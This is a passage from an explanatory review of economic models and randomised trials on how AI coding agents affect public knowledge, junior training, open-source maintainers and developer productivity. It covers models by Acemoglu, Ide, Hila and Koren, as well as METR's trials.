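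The table gives long-run results for a hypothetical case that starts with plenty of public knowledge. In this case, 10,000 people share what they learn, with α = 1.2, *D* = 0.1, and *Y*₀ = *u* = *v* = 1. People gain only if they get both parts right, and the burden of effort is too small to matter.

| Precision of AI advice, *A* | General part right | Specific part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
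| 0 | 98% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 76% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 78% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 79% | 0% |

Success first rises with the accuracy of the advice because people get the specific part right more often and still know plenty about the general part. Further improvements help less and less, while each loss of public knowledge hurts more because less of it is left. When accuracy reaches about 0.56, the high-knowledge state disappears and long-run success drops from 43% to zero. But at every level of public knowledge, each person does better with more accurate advice, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider policies that deliberately make AI advice less accurate.

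Sharing knowledge more widely helps only a little. Increasing the number of people from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the critical accuracy in the example from 0.56 to 1.15. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in very large communities, the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of community size.

Collapse would also be gradual. If all contributions in the example stopped at once, the chance of getting the general part right would still be 64% after ten periods. Each period in the model is a new cohort, so people could have time to notice the decline and respond.

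### Experts who keep contributing

Everyone in the model is identical and cuts back at the same time. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real populations include older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on what they know. The grandmother comparison comes from the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who argue that women past childbearing age shaped human evolution by providing for their descendants. These experts don't contribute to solve their own next problem, so AI advice gives them no reason to stop. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the stability result, because public knowledge could no longer settle at zero.

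The objection is correct, and very few such experts are needed. Suppose that in the example they keep supplying 1.3% of the total that everybody contributed before AI. With AI advice at 0.6, long-run success is then 62% instead of zero, partly because the surviving knowledge gives others a reason to make some effort. As the advice improves further, success falls to about 58% and then rises back towards 67%, its level without AI.

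Acemoglu and colleagues had already found something similar in an extension where AI produces a steady flow of new general knowledge. The stock of public knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, although better advice still lowers it. Robbins's argument therefore rules out a collapse in public knowledge, but not a decline. It also assumes that experts keep contributing no matter what their tools can do. A senior developer who answers questions out of professional pride might continue, but one who writes documentation because an employer pays for it might stop.

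In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer, by contrast, considers the model too optimistic. Fetzer argues that financial markets reward private predictions and underpay the people who validate and replicate knowledge. This is a reason to expect less public knowledge with or without AI, but Fetzer does not estimate how much less.

There are also reasons to doubt that complete collapse could happen in programming. The settings change that stopped the payment failures was valuable even though nobody understood the library. If specific knowledge has some value on its own, people keep studying their own problems after public knowledge is gone, and their effort starts to rebuild it. Coding agents can also read and test a library's source code, so their advice isn't limited to the user's own situation, and they could even write the bug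 report.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a machine can check the answers, as in games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs. Parts of programming can also be checked this way. Their model fits better for knowledge that no test can supply, such as why a team rejected an earlier design or which faults appear only when thousands of customers use a system at once.

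### How juniors pay for their training

The experts in Robbins's argument were once beginners, and somebody trained them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines what happens to that training when machines take over beginners' tasks. It focuses on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which design will be hard to change in two years. People acquire it mainly by working with someone who has it. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' 2026 study of engineers at a Fortune 500 firm, in which younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

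A beginner might pay for such a mentor, but few have the money. Banks won't readily lend it, because they cannot verify what a trainee has learned or repossess those skills if the trainee defaults. The mentor cannot easily claim a share of the trainee's future earnings either. So beginners accept less than their work is worth while they learn, which is possible only if they have useful work to offer.

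In the June 2026 version of Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each project needs an expert and *N* routine tasks. Machines do *I* of the tasks and novices do the other *N* − *I*, with each novice doing one. A novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. Only the most skilled experts attract novices and run projects, so each generation learns from the best of the one before. In the long run output grows each period by the factor

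(*N* − *I*)^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts stand further above the rest. Growth is faster when each leading expert trains more novices.

Ide illustrates the effect of automation with *N* at 2.7, *I* at 1, θ at 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. With these values, output grows by 30% a period. By Ide's formula, if machines take over another 0.5 of the tasks, output immediately rises by 68%. Part of the gain comes from the machines' higher productivity, and the rest from experts who previously had no novices and can now hire the ones that leading experts no longer need. But growth falls to 10% a period, and after three periods output is slightly below what it would have been without the extra automation.

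In this example, novices who would have joined a leading expert learn from a weaker one instead, and later pass on less to their own trainees. Because every novice still has a job, a count of junior jobs would not reveal this harm.

The leading experts in Ide's model make this choice even though they look ahead. The training they give is so valuable that novices would work for them without pay. Novices would pay for a place if they could borrow, but wages cannot fall below zero. The expert therefore gets only part of the training's value, and may replace a novice with a machine even when the novice and their future trainees lose more than the expert gains. Ide proves that total welfare falls when people care enough about the future. The manager in Caosun and Aral's model ignores what a worker's skill is worth in other jobs, while the loss ignored in Ide's model also falls on people who have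 not yet started work.

### The size of the growth loss

The September 2025 version of Ide's article includes a rough estimate for the whole US economy, based on a related model in which novices can also come up with new ideas. Annual growth falls, in percentage points, by

100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a* × *x*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

Growth before automation, *g*, is 2%, each career stage lasts *T* = 20 years, and θ is 0.5. Passing on tacit knowledge accounts for a share *x* = 65% of growth, and AI automates a share *a* of entry-level tasks.

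| Share of entry-level tasks automated | Fall in annual growth | Output gain after ten years | Output loss after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.71% | 3.76% |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7% | 19.78% |

The ten-year gains come from other economists' forecasts. The slower growth would cancel those gains about 13 years after it began in the first case and about 20 years in the second.

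Ide says the exercise is not a formal calibration or a forecast, and it does not appear in the main text of the 2026 version. The result depends heavily on *x*. If passing on tacit knowledge accounted for half as much growth, automating 30% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.35. The calculation also excludes new kinds of junior work and any help AI gives to innovation.

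### Objections to the apprenticeship model

Automation could lead top experts to train more people, because it saves them time. A senior developer who no longer supervises three juniors through routine work might run two projects and take one or two juniors on each. Ide models this possibility in an extension where supervision time limits how many projects an expert can run. If total supervision time is the sum of the time each task needs, automation always reduces the number of novices per expert. Under a more favourable rule for combining supervision times (Ide's parameter η at 0.5), the number can rise. With 37% of tasks already automated, it rises only if supervising a machine takes less than about 15% of the time needed to supervise a novice. It is unclear whether coding agents meet that standard, since somebody still has to check what they write.

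Ide's mechanism also depends on leading employers being unable to pay juniors any less than they do. The wage floor in the model is zero, which Ide interprets broadly to include junior bankers and doctors whose pay is low for the hours they work. Junior developers at leading software companies often earn good salaries, so those companies could in principle charge for training by paying less, which would give them a reason to keep training juniors. If minimum wages, customary pay scales or fear of losing trained staff to rivals kept them from cutting pay, the same problem would arise at a wage above zero.

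Contracts may change too. Ide cites a 2025 model by Garicano and Rayo in which AI shortens the period when trainees are useful but makes expertise more valuable later. That later value gives trainees more reason to stay until they have finished learning, which can keep apprenticeships going. Ide also finds that automating entry-level tasks that teach nothing raises output without harming training.

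The evidence for the central mechanism is indirect. Ide cites research which found that economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. This supports the claim that a first workplace matters. Studies of AI and junior hiring have mixed results, and Ide notes that they do not yet follow displaced juniors to their next employers.

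### From one person's habits to a group's

Public knowledge and training take years to run down, but an unchecked change can cost a colleague an afternoon this week. Hila starts with how individuals decide what to check, and distinguishes five strategies. Applied to programming, they are:

- **Reflective augmentation:** the developer looks for flaws in the AI's code and keeps only what they can justify themselves.
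- **Collaborative synthesis:** the developer sets goals and limits, and revises drafts with the AI in turns.
- **Supervisory verification:** the AI writes the code, and the developer accepts it only after testing or reviewing it.
- **Selective offloading:** the developer chooses among the other methods according to how much a mistake would cost.
- **Instrumental delegation:** the developer accepts the code by default and looks closer only when something visibly breaks. In programming this comes close to vibe coding, which means building software by telling an agent what is wanted, with little or no reading of the code.

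People move between strategies as their trust in the AI changes, as they notice errors and as checking becomes more or less burdensome. Hila expects users who want to understand their work to delegate more as trust grows, then pull back when errors appear. Cautious users end up checking mainly what matters most. Users who care about volume settle into delegation because they rarely check, so they find few errors and have little reason to change. Hila offers these paths as plausible and does not derive them from data or simulations.

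Individual habits become a group outcome in one of three ways. When people don't communicate, the outcome depends only on how many of them have each habit. If most people on a team care about volume, the team will produce a lot of unchecked code, even if every member assumes the others are careful.

On the second route, people respond to signals from those around them, such as how much a colleague ships and what the colleague says about using AI. Hila expects visible output to spread delegation and open discussion to spread careful use, because people who agree on a standard tend to feel bound by it. That expectation draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. It is optimistic for the ten developers in the prisoner's dilemma, though less so for groups like those Ostrom studied. Hila also recognises that people may hide their AI use to save face.

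The third route is for institutions to set disclosure rules, keep records of where work came from, carry out audits and impose penalties. These measures change the payoffs directly, so they can work even among people who never meet.

Hila writes each route as an equation. For the first, the state of the group is Ω = *F*(π), where π is the share of people on each path. The equations for the other routes add the network of contacts and the institutional rules. Hila doesn't specify the functions, so the equations show which variables matter but can't predict how much unchecked work a given team will produce.

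### Which trap the lock-in equation describes

Hila's version of Arthur's formula, *U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*, gives the value of delegating when *n* people do so. The type of trap depends on how this value compares with the value of working carefully, which the formula does not give.

Suppose a group of ten developers has *r* at 1, and careful work is worth 5 plus 1 for each person who works carefully. If all ten are careful, each gets 15. If all ten delegate and *P*/*C* has fallen to 3, each gets 13. A developer who went back to careful work alone would get only 6, so nobody would do it, and everyone remains worse off than if all ten were careful.

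How a group reaches mass delegation depends on the payoff to the first person who delegates. If *P*/*C* is 16 for that person, they get 17 by delegating, which is more than they get from careful work. If quality then declines steadily as others follow, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If *P*/*C* starts at 10, the first delegator gets only 11 and would do better to stay careful. Careful work is then stable too, and the group is in a coordination game. Hila treats mass delegation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the equation allows either game.

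Hila assumes the fall in quality and states the assumption in two different ways. In the text, quality may rise at first and decline only past a threshold, but under the condition printed with the equation it falls throughout. Hila also assumes the order of the payoffs in both games, and the results that follow are standard game theory. Foresight can help if the same people meet repeatedly, because they can respond to someone's carelessness by being careless in return. That threat is realistic within a team but not between strangers who use the same library.

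### What would count against each model

The models' assumptions are about behaviour that researchers could observe in software development.

| Model | Who loses | How they lose | Evidence against it in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Other developers and later cohorts | People who get accurate AI advice learn less and add less to public knowledge | Developers with better agents contribute as many useful bug reports and explanations as before |
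| Ide | Juniors and the people they would later train | Leading experts take on fewer juniors, who learn from weaker mentors instead | Leading teams automate junior tasks but train as many juniors as before, or juniors with weaker mentors do just as well later |
| Hila | Colleagues and users of the work | Careful developers fall behind, so they delegate too and errors spread | Developers who check their code do as well as those who don't, or quality holds up as delegation spreads |

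## A model of open-source software when AI agents do the reading

The faulty library in the payment-service example was open-source software, meaning its code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. Companies build most of their software on open-source packages, ready-made pieces of code for jobs such as encrypting data or drawing charts. The average application uses more than 1,100 open-source components, according to Kapernikov, a technology company. Kapernikov also cites a 2024 Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, observes that almost every piece of software depends on open source, and therefore on the people who publish its packages.

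A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes it accepts. Users can take the code without paying or contacting the maintainer, so maintainers' rewards depend heavily on the users who engage with the project. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists several such rewards. Someone who reads the documentation may discover the maintainer's paid product or offer consulting work, and a well-known project can lead to a job. Bug reports show where the code fails. Contact with users also brings in future maintainers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes the "onion model", in which passive users become active, some of them begin to submit corrections, and a few become core developers.

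A coding agent can choose a package, read its documentation and install it without the user ever learning the package's name. The user still benefits from the code, but the maintainer gets only a download. In January 2026, Koren and three other economists published a model of what happens when most use of open-source software happens this way.

### Developers, users and shared packages

Developers in the model first decide whether to start a project at a cost *C*, without knowing how good it will be. Once they have finished it and can see its quality, they decide whether to share it, which costs a further *S* for work such as writing documentation. Good projects are rare. The chance that a project's quality exceeds *x* is *x*^(−γ), and Koren and colleagues set γ at 3, so one project in eight is at least twice as good as the worst.

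Users are often programmers writing a script or an internal tool. Each picks one package, and a package of quality *q* attracts users in proportion to *q*^σ. The higher σ is, the more readily users swap one package for another. Each user is worth *R* to the developer, in money or other rewards, and developers share a project if its users bring in at least *S*.

With σ at 1.5, the average shared project brings in 2*S*. If the number of users is set to 1, all projects together bring in *R*, so the number of shared packages is

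*N* = *R*/(2*S*)

Sharing costs use up half of the total reward. Developers keep starting projects until the other half only just covers development, so the number of projects they start is

*M* = *R*/(2*C*)

Developers also build with other people's packages, so software lowers the cost of making software. If *W* is the value of all available packages to someone who uses them, then *C* is proportional to *W*^(−β), and

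*W* = *u* × *Q* × *N*^(1/σ)

where *u* is how easy packages are to use and *Q* is their average quality. Koren and colleagues set β at 1/3, so making packages 1% more valuable cuts development costs by about a third of a percent. Average quality is proportional to (*M*/*N*)^(1/γ). It rises when developers start more projects for each one they share, because only the better ones then attract enough users.

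### Cheaper development against lost engagement

Users can work with a package directly or through AI, and each chooses whichever suits them better. If AI-mediated use is on average ζ times as productive as direct use, the share of users who choose it is

*v* = ζ^θ/(1 + ζ^θ)

where θ measures how close the two ways of working are as substitutes. With θ at 3, a 70% share corresponds to AI-mediated use being about a third more productive. Having the choice raises ease of use from 1 to

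*u* = (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ)

This helps developers as well as users, because packages that are easier to build on make new software cheaper to develop. But if maintainers earn only from direct users, their reward *R* falls to a fraction 1 − *v* of its earlier level.

The loss of engagement, which lowers developers' reward, outweighs the gain in ease of use for two reasons. First, developers respond more strongly to the reward. In the model, a 1% rise in ease of use increases the number of projects started by about 0.38%, while a 1% fall in the reward reduces it by 1.25%. Ease of use affects only the part of development that relies on existing packages, whereas the reward is the return on all of it. The response to the reward exceeds 1% because having fewer packages makes development harder, which discourages still more developers. Second, the reward changes by more. When 70% of use goes through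 AI, ease of use rises by 49% but the reward falls by 70%.

### The case of 70% AI-mediated use

If the stock of packages stayed the same, development would become about 12% cheaper, since 1.49^(−1/3) is about 0.88. But the number of shared packages falls by 70%, in line with the reward. This multiplies the value available to users by 0.3^(2/3), or 0.45, while easier use multiplies it by 1.49, leaving 67% of the earlier value. Higher development costs and lower average quality then reduce it to 64%, so user welfare falls by about 36%. By the same formulas, development ends up costing 16% more than before AI, because the packages that made it cheap have become scarcer.

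In the model, good projects disappear along with weak ones, because developers must commit resources to a project before they know whether it will be good. The number of projects started falls by 74%, and so does the number of packages above any given high standard.

The users are in a prisoner's dilemma like that of the ten developers. Suppose a user gets 1 when everyone works with packages directly. The first person to use AI gets 1.49. Once everyone uses AI, each gets 0.64, but a person who was the only one to give it up would get just 0.43. No single user's attention noticeably affects maintainers' rewards, so nobody has a reason to go back.

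Unlike in the models of skill loss, the outcome here doesn't depend on history. Koren and colleagues prove that their baseline model has a single equilibrium, so if users returned to direct use together, the packages would eventually return too. The model includes neither a timescale for this recovery nor a stock of older software. Real packages developed years ago may survive for a long time on low rewards, as long as somebody maintains them.

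### How far earnings could fall

Cheaper development allows developers to accept somewhat lower earnings. Koren and colleagues calculate how much lower before fewer of them start projects. The reward per user must stay at or above (1 − *v*)^ω of its earlier level, where

ω = (1/θ)/(1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With their values, ω is 0.1, and 0.3^0.1 is about 0.89, so earnings per user can fall by at most 11%. To stay within that limit, an AI-mediated user would have to bring the maintainer at least 84% as much as a direct user does, for example through revenue sharing by AI companies. If AI-mediated users brought nothing, at least 84% of maintainers' earnings would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants.

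The 11% limit preserves the number of projects started, which is a stricter goal than keeping users as well off as before. Users can be as well off with fewer packages if each is easier to use. In the same equations, the gain from easier use exactly offsets the loss of variety when the reward falls by 45%. Either of the 84% requirements then drops to about 35%. A policy to protect users would therefore need to replace much less of maintainers' lost income than the 11% limit suggests.

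### When only developers use AI

Koren and colleagues also describe a short run in which developers build packages with AI while users still read the documentation themselves. The reward per user doesn't change, so AI's only effect is to make development cheaper. The table gives the results of their formulas for both cases with *v* at 70%.

| Change from before AI | Only developers use AI | Users rely on AI too |
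|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Cost of development | −14% | +16% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

In the short run, developers start more projects but share no more than before, because the extra projects compete for the same users. Koren and colleagues connect the unshared projects with complaints about "AI slop", the mass of unused AI-generated code in public repositories.

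This phase seems unlikely to last. The users in the model are mostly programmers, and programmers who build with AI have little reason to keep reading documentation themselves. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found coding agents already ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects.

So far the supply of software has grown, as in the short-run case. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, and cites research that found more new applications across software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. *AI has taken over open source*, by the security company Socket, fits the model less well. Socket sees the influence of AI tools from January 2026 in the creation of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, even after excluding packages with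 fewer than 100 downloads a week. In the short-run case, the number of packages that people share and use should have stayed level. Most likely, AI has made software easier to share as well as to develop, which the model doesn't allow for, though some of those downloads may come from automated systems.

### Whether maintainers live on attention

The 70% fall in shared packages follows from the assumption that maintainers earn only from direct users. *Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a blog post written in reply, calls this assumption shaky and doubts that projects depend so much on contact with users. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, distinguishes people who publish code to build a company or product from those who want to look like contributors and those who want to make other developers' lives easier. The model's loss of earnings would not apply to volunteers who expect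 nothing back.

However, Koren and colleagues define the reward broadly enough to include some of this. In an interview on the Practical AI podcast, Koren counted the pleasure of solving other people's problems among the incentives, and argued that even a hobby developer is happier with more users. That pleasure probably depends on hearing from users. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at EuroPython that kept returning to the loss of human connection. The discussion shows that some maintainers value contact for its own sake, but a group of fifteen who chose to attend can't show how common that is.

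Contact with users can also burden maintainers. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions pile up most on large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. The model leaves this burden out because it counts every direct user as a benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the subject, nevertheless cites curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, as an example of what the model predicts, because curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people to report security flaws. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained that a fifth of the security reports in 2025 were AI-generated slop. But the model predicts harm to maintainers from too little engagement of any kind, not from too many worthless reports.

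The main version of the model also leaves out projects that companies pay for. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. They judge that such funding falls well short of 84% of maintainers' rewards in many parts of open source. It may well exceed the 35% that would keep users as well off as before, but nobody seems to have measured the share well enough to tell.

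Companies that sell open-source products report few signs of collapse. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to Linux Foundation research in which 72% of such companies saw a net positive impact from AI. These companies have paying customers, so their experience is weak evidence about volunteers whose only reward was reputation. The losses may therefore be concentrated in small, unfunded packages, some of which support a lot of other software.

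### How easily users can do without a package

Koren and colleagues had no direct estimate of σ, which measures how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so they took a value from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. They suspect that packages are harder to replace than games, which would make the true σ lower and the welfare loss larger. User welfare falls by about half if σ is 1.2 and by 20% if it is 2.

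The value of θ comes from experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%. Those experiments mostly tested earlier coding assistants, and agents can do far more of the work. At 70% AI-mediated use, θ = 3 means that the option of using AI makes packages 1.49 times as valuable to users. If that option made packages more than 2.23 times as valuable, users would be better off despite having 70% fewer packages.

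Koren and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that θ is larger than σ. They justify this on the grounds that two ways of using the same package are closer substitutes than two different packages. The assumption is plausible, but the rapid spread of AI tools doesn't confirm it. As they acknowledge, adoption could be rapid either because the two ways of working are nearly equivalent or because AI is much better, and users lose far more in the first case.

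An agent may also write the code it needs instead of installing a package, which the model doesn't include. Koren accepted in the interview that programmers might eventually need only a few core libraries, which would have to be very well maintained. Losing many smaller packages would then matter less. It would still do some harm, because a maintainer can fix a fault in a shared library once for everybody, while a thousand companies with their own generated versions would each have to find it.

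### AI as a maintainer

A developer in the model pays once to share a project and never has to maintain it, whereas real software needs continual repair. Koren said in the interview that open source would deteriorate if everyone stopped contributing, because people would keep finding vulnerabilities and nobody would fix them. The model may therefore understate the harm from lost rewards. It also leaves out the possibility that AI does much of the upkeep.

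*AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing platform WordPress, to which Balter had made only seven changes in 2023. AI agents then took over the chores, and Balter could review their work in minutes instead of spending evenings on upkeep. Balter advises other maintainers to read every change and keep the decisions for themselves, so the agents' work is still checked by someone who already knew the code.

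A lower sharing cost *S* can represent such savings. If AI halved *S*, the number of shared packages would fall by 40% instead of 70%, and user welfare by 17% instead of 36%. If sorting through bad submissions doubled *S*, packages would fall by 85% and welfare by 51%. So whether AI raises or lowers maintainers' workload matters about as much as any of the borrowed values. Koren and colleagues write that a higher sharing cost encourages developers to start projects, but their formula implies the opposite.

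It is unclear how much maintenance AI already does. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software relies on most. The share of changes with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. RedMonk, an analyst firm, used a narrower definition and found declared AI involvement in less than 1% of about 24,000 changes to 15 important projects in the first half of 2026. Both figures are minimums, since many developers don't declare their use of AI.

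Stenberg doubts that AI can take over the job. In *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, he says AI tools are much better at finding problems than at fixing them, and that people who don't understand their code will have to rely on AI for every later repair. Succession is another problem. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) examines projects whose maintainers use AI heavily and refuse all code from outsiders, though they still draw on users' knowledge. Such a project can run efficiently, but it closes the path by which users used to become maintainers. The damage would appear only when the present maintainers left, much as the loss of training in Ide's model appears a generation later.

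### Downloads without attention

Some replies to the model point to rising downloads. Petabridge's *AI Won't Kill Open Source* notes that Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling websites, more than doubled its downloads in 2025. But rising downloads are compatible with the model, which is about a gap between use and reward. An agent that installs a package adds to the download count without giving the maintainer a reader or a customer.

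Koren described a more direct test in the podcast interview. The team wrote functional descriptions of 100 popular websites, without naming any technology, and asked seven AI models to build each site. They stopped each model once it had chosen its packages. They compared the models' release dates with weekly counts of each package's npm downloads and GitHub stars. Users give stars to projects they like, so the team treated stars as a sign of human attention.

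A package's weekly downloads rose by about 3% to 5% for each additional website for which models recommended it. Stars stayed flat or fell. Koren called the results preliminary, and they don't appear in the abstract of the discussion paper that Koren and colleagues published with the Centre for Economic Policy Research.

The experiment supports the first step of the argument, that AI can increase use without increasing attention. But stars are an imperfect measure of attention. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, found that one had 67,500 stars but only 42,000 downloads a month, while another had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads. It attributes such gaps partly to automated build systems, which download the same package repeatedly, and to corporate users, who rarely award stars. A package could also become established enough for AI models to recommend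 it just as the early enthusiasm that earns stars fades.

The later steps, from less attention to lower rewards and from lower rewards to fewer packages, remain largely untested. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, 2026) found that in open-source projects that had adopted coding agents, the agents were changing the structure of participation but not displacing human contributors. That result doesn't refute the model, because projects that adopt agents are a different group from projects that lose readers to them. A stronger test would follow packages that AI models suddenly began to recommend and record whether their maintainers earned less, answered fewer bug reports or stopped releasing new versions.

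## Controlled trials of speed and learning

Most of the models assume that handing work to AI benefits the person who does it, and the models of skill loss also assume that it weakens that person's ability to work without AI. Randomised trials can test both assumptions. Researchers assign AI use at random, so a clear difference between the groups is unlikely to arise only because more motivated or more skilled people chose the tools. Some trials have measured speed over months of ordinary work, but trials on learning to program have mostly lasted an hour or two.

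### A slowdown that developers did not notice

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of speed between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date.

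The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown no longer holds, but developers' mistaken belief about the tool's speed still matters for explaining dependence. Developers who adopt a tool because they misjudge its speed are not in a collective action problem, since accurate information could change their minds. A slower tool may also be worth having if it makes the work less tiring, which recorded hours don't measure.

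### The late-2025 trial and the people who stayed out

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results the following February. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR (2026) compares the estimates from both trials:

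| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for late 2025 include zero, so these results alone are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the time AI saved, because some developers and tasks never entered it. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

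Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 42, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial would show no saving.

METR reported other problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task took. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI.

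The argument that the trial understates the benefit depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and in early 2025 they had badly misjudged its effect. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's reading. The 12% is still far below a saving of 18 hours in 20, though it comes only from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand.

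Some posts presented the 18% as the trial's overall result, although it describes only ten developers. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to those posts but wrote that METR could not complete the experiment. METR did run the trial and publish estimates, but warned that they were unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

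### What a refusal reveals

Bowley infers from the refusals that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it, but METR estimates that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. Developers who are unwilling to work without AI may also still be able to. One participant compared doing too much by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is unappealing but still possible.

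The refusals do show a switching cost. For some developers, $50 an hour was not enough to make up for doing half their tasks without AI. They could have refused even if they had lost no skills, because they would get less done.

Some of the measured speedup could, however, reflect skill loss. METR compares time with AI to time without it, so AI would appear more helpful if developers had become worse at working without it. The ratio of the two times fell from 1.19 in early 2025 to 0.82 among the returning developers. If AI-assisted work took as long as before, unaided work would have to take 45% longer to produce that change. Such a large loss of skill within a year is hard to believe, so better tools presumably account for most of the change. These data could not be used to detect a loss of a few per cent.

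### Trials with newer agents

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a stronger model released a few months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot shows how quickly the tools are improving, but it had no unaided group, so it can't show how much time AI saves over working without it.

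Asking people how much AI helps them also avoids refusals, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that proved wrong in early 2025. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were so large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between AI's estimated and measured effects. METR (2026) has also tried estimating time savings from records of agent sessions, but only for seven of its staff over one month.

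Field experiments that randomly assign developers access to AI have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout, reports that they range from no significant change in merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepts) to a significant increase. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a literature review, identified 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five.

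Practice with the tools also matters. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared work with and without agents on two days at a company and found that the solutions made with agents were worse. The gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day, but the gap in functionality mostly remained. Brief trials of people new to agents may therefore underestimate the eventual benefit.

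Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a longer trial with social scientists, who often write code to analyse data. In the trial, 400 researchers new to coding agents could use Claude Code free for two months. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper. The comparison was also weaker than it sounds, because 35% of the control group used AI for analysis anyway, against 42% of those with free access.

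The same research followed people who had chosen to use agents, and who did produce more research than non-adopters. This may be because productive researchers are quicker to adopt new tools. Software companies face the same problem if they judge agents by comparing enthusiastic users with everyone else.

Adoption very probably saves experienced developers time now, but the evidence is mainly that the models have improved rapidly and that METR's late-2025 figures are clearly biased. None of these trials gives a reliable estimate of how much time current agents save compared with unaided work.

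### Three reasons for a low score without AI

A developer who does badly without AI may never have learned the skill, may have lost it through disuse, or may still have it but be performing below their ability that day, for example because they have become impatient with slow work. Someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, someone who lost it needs practice, and someone having a bad day may need no remedy.

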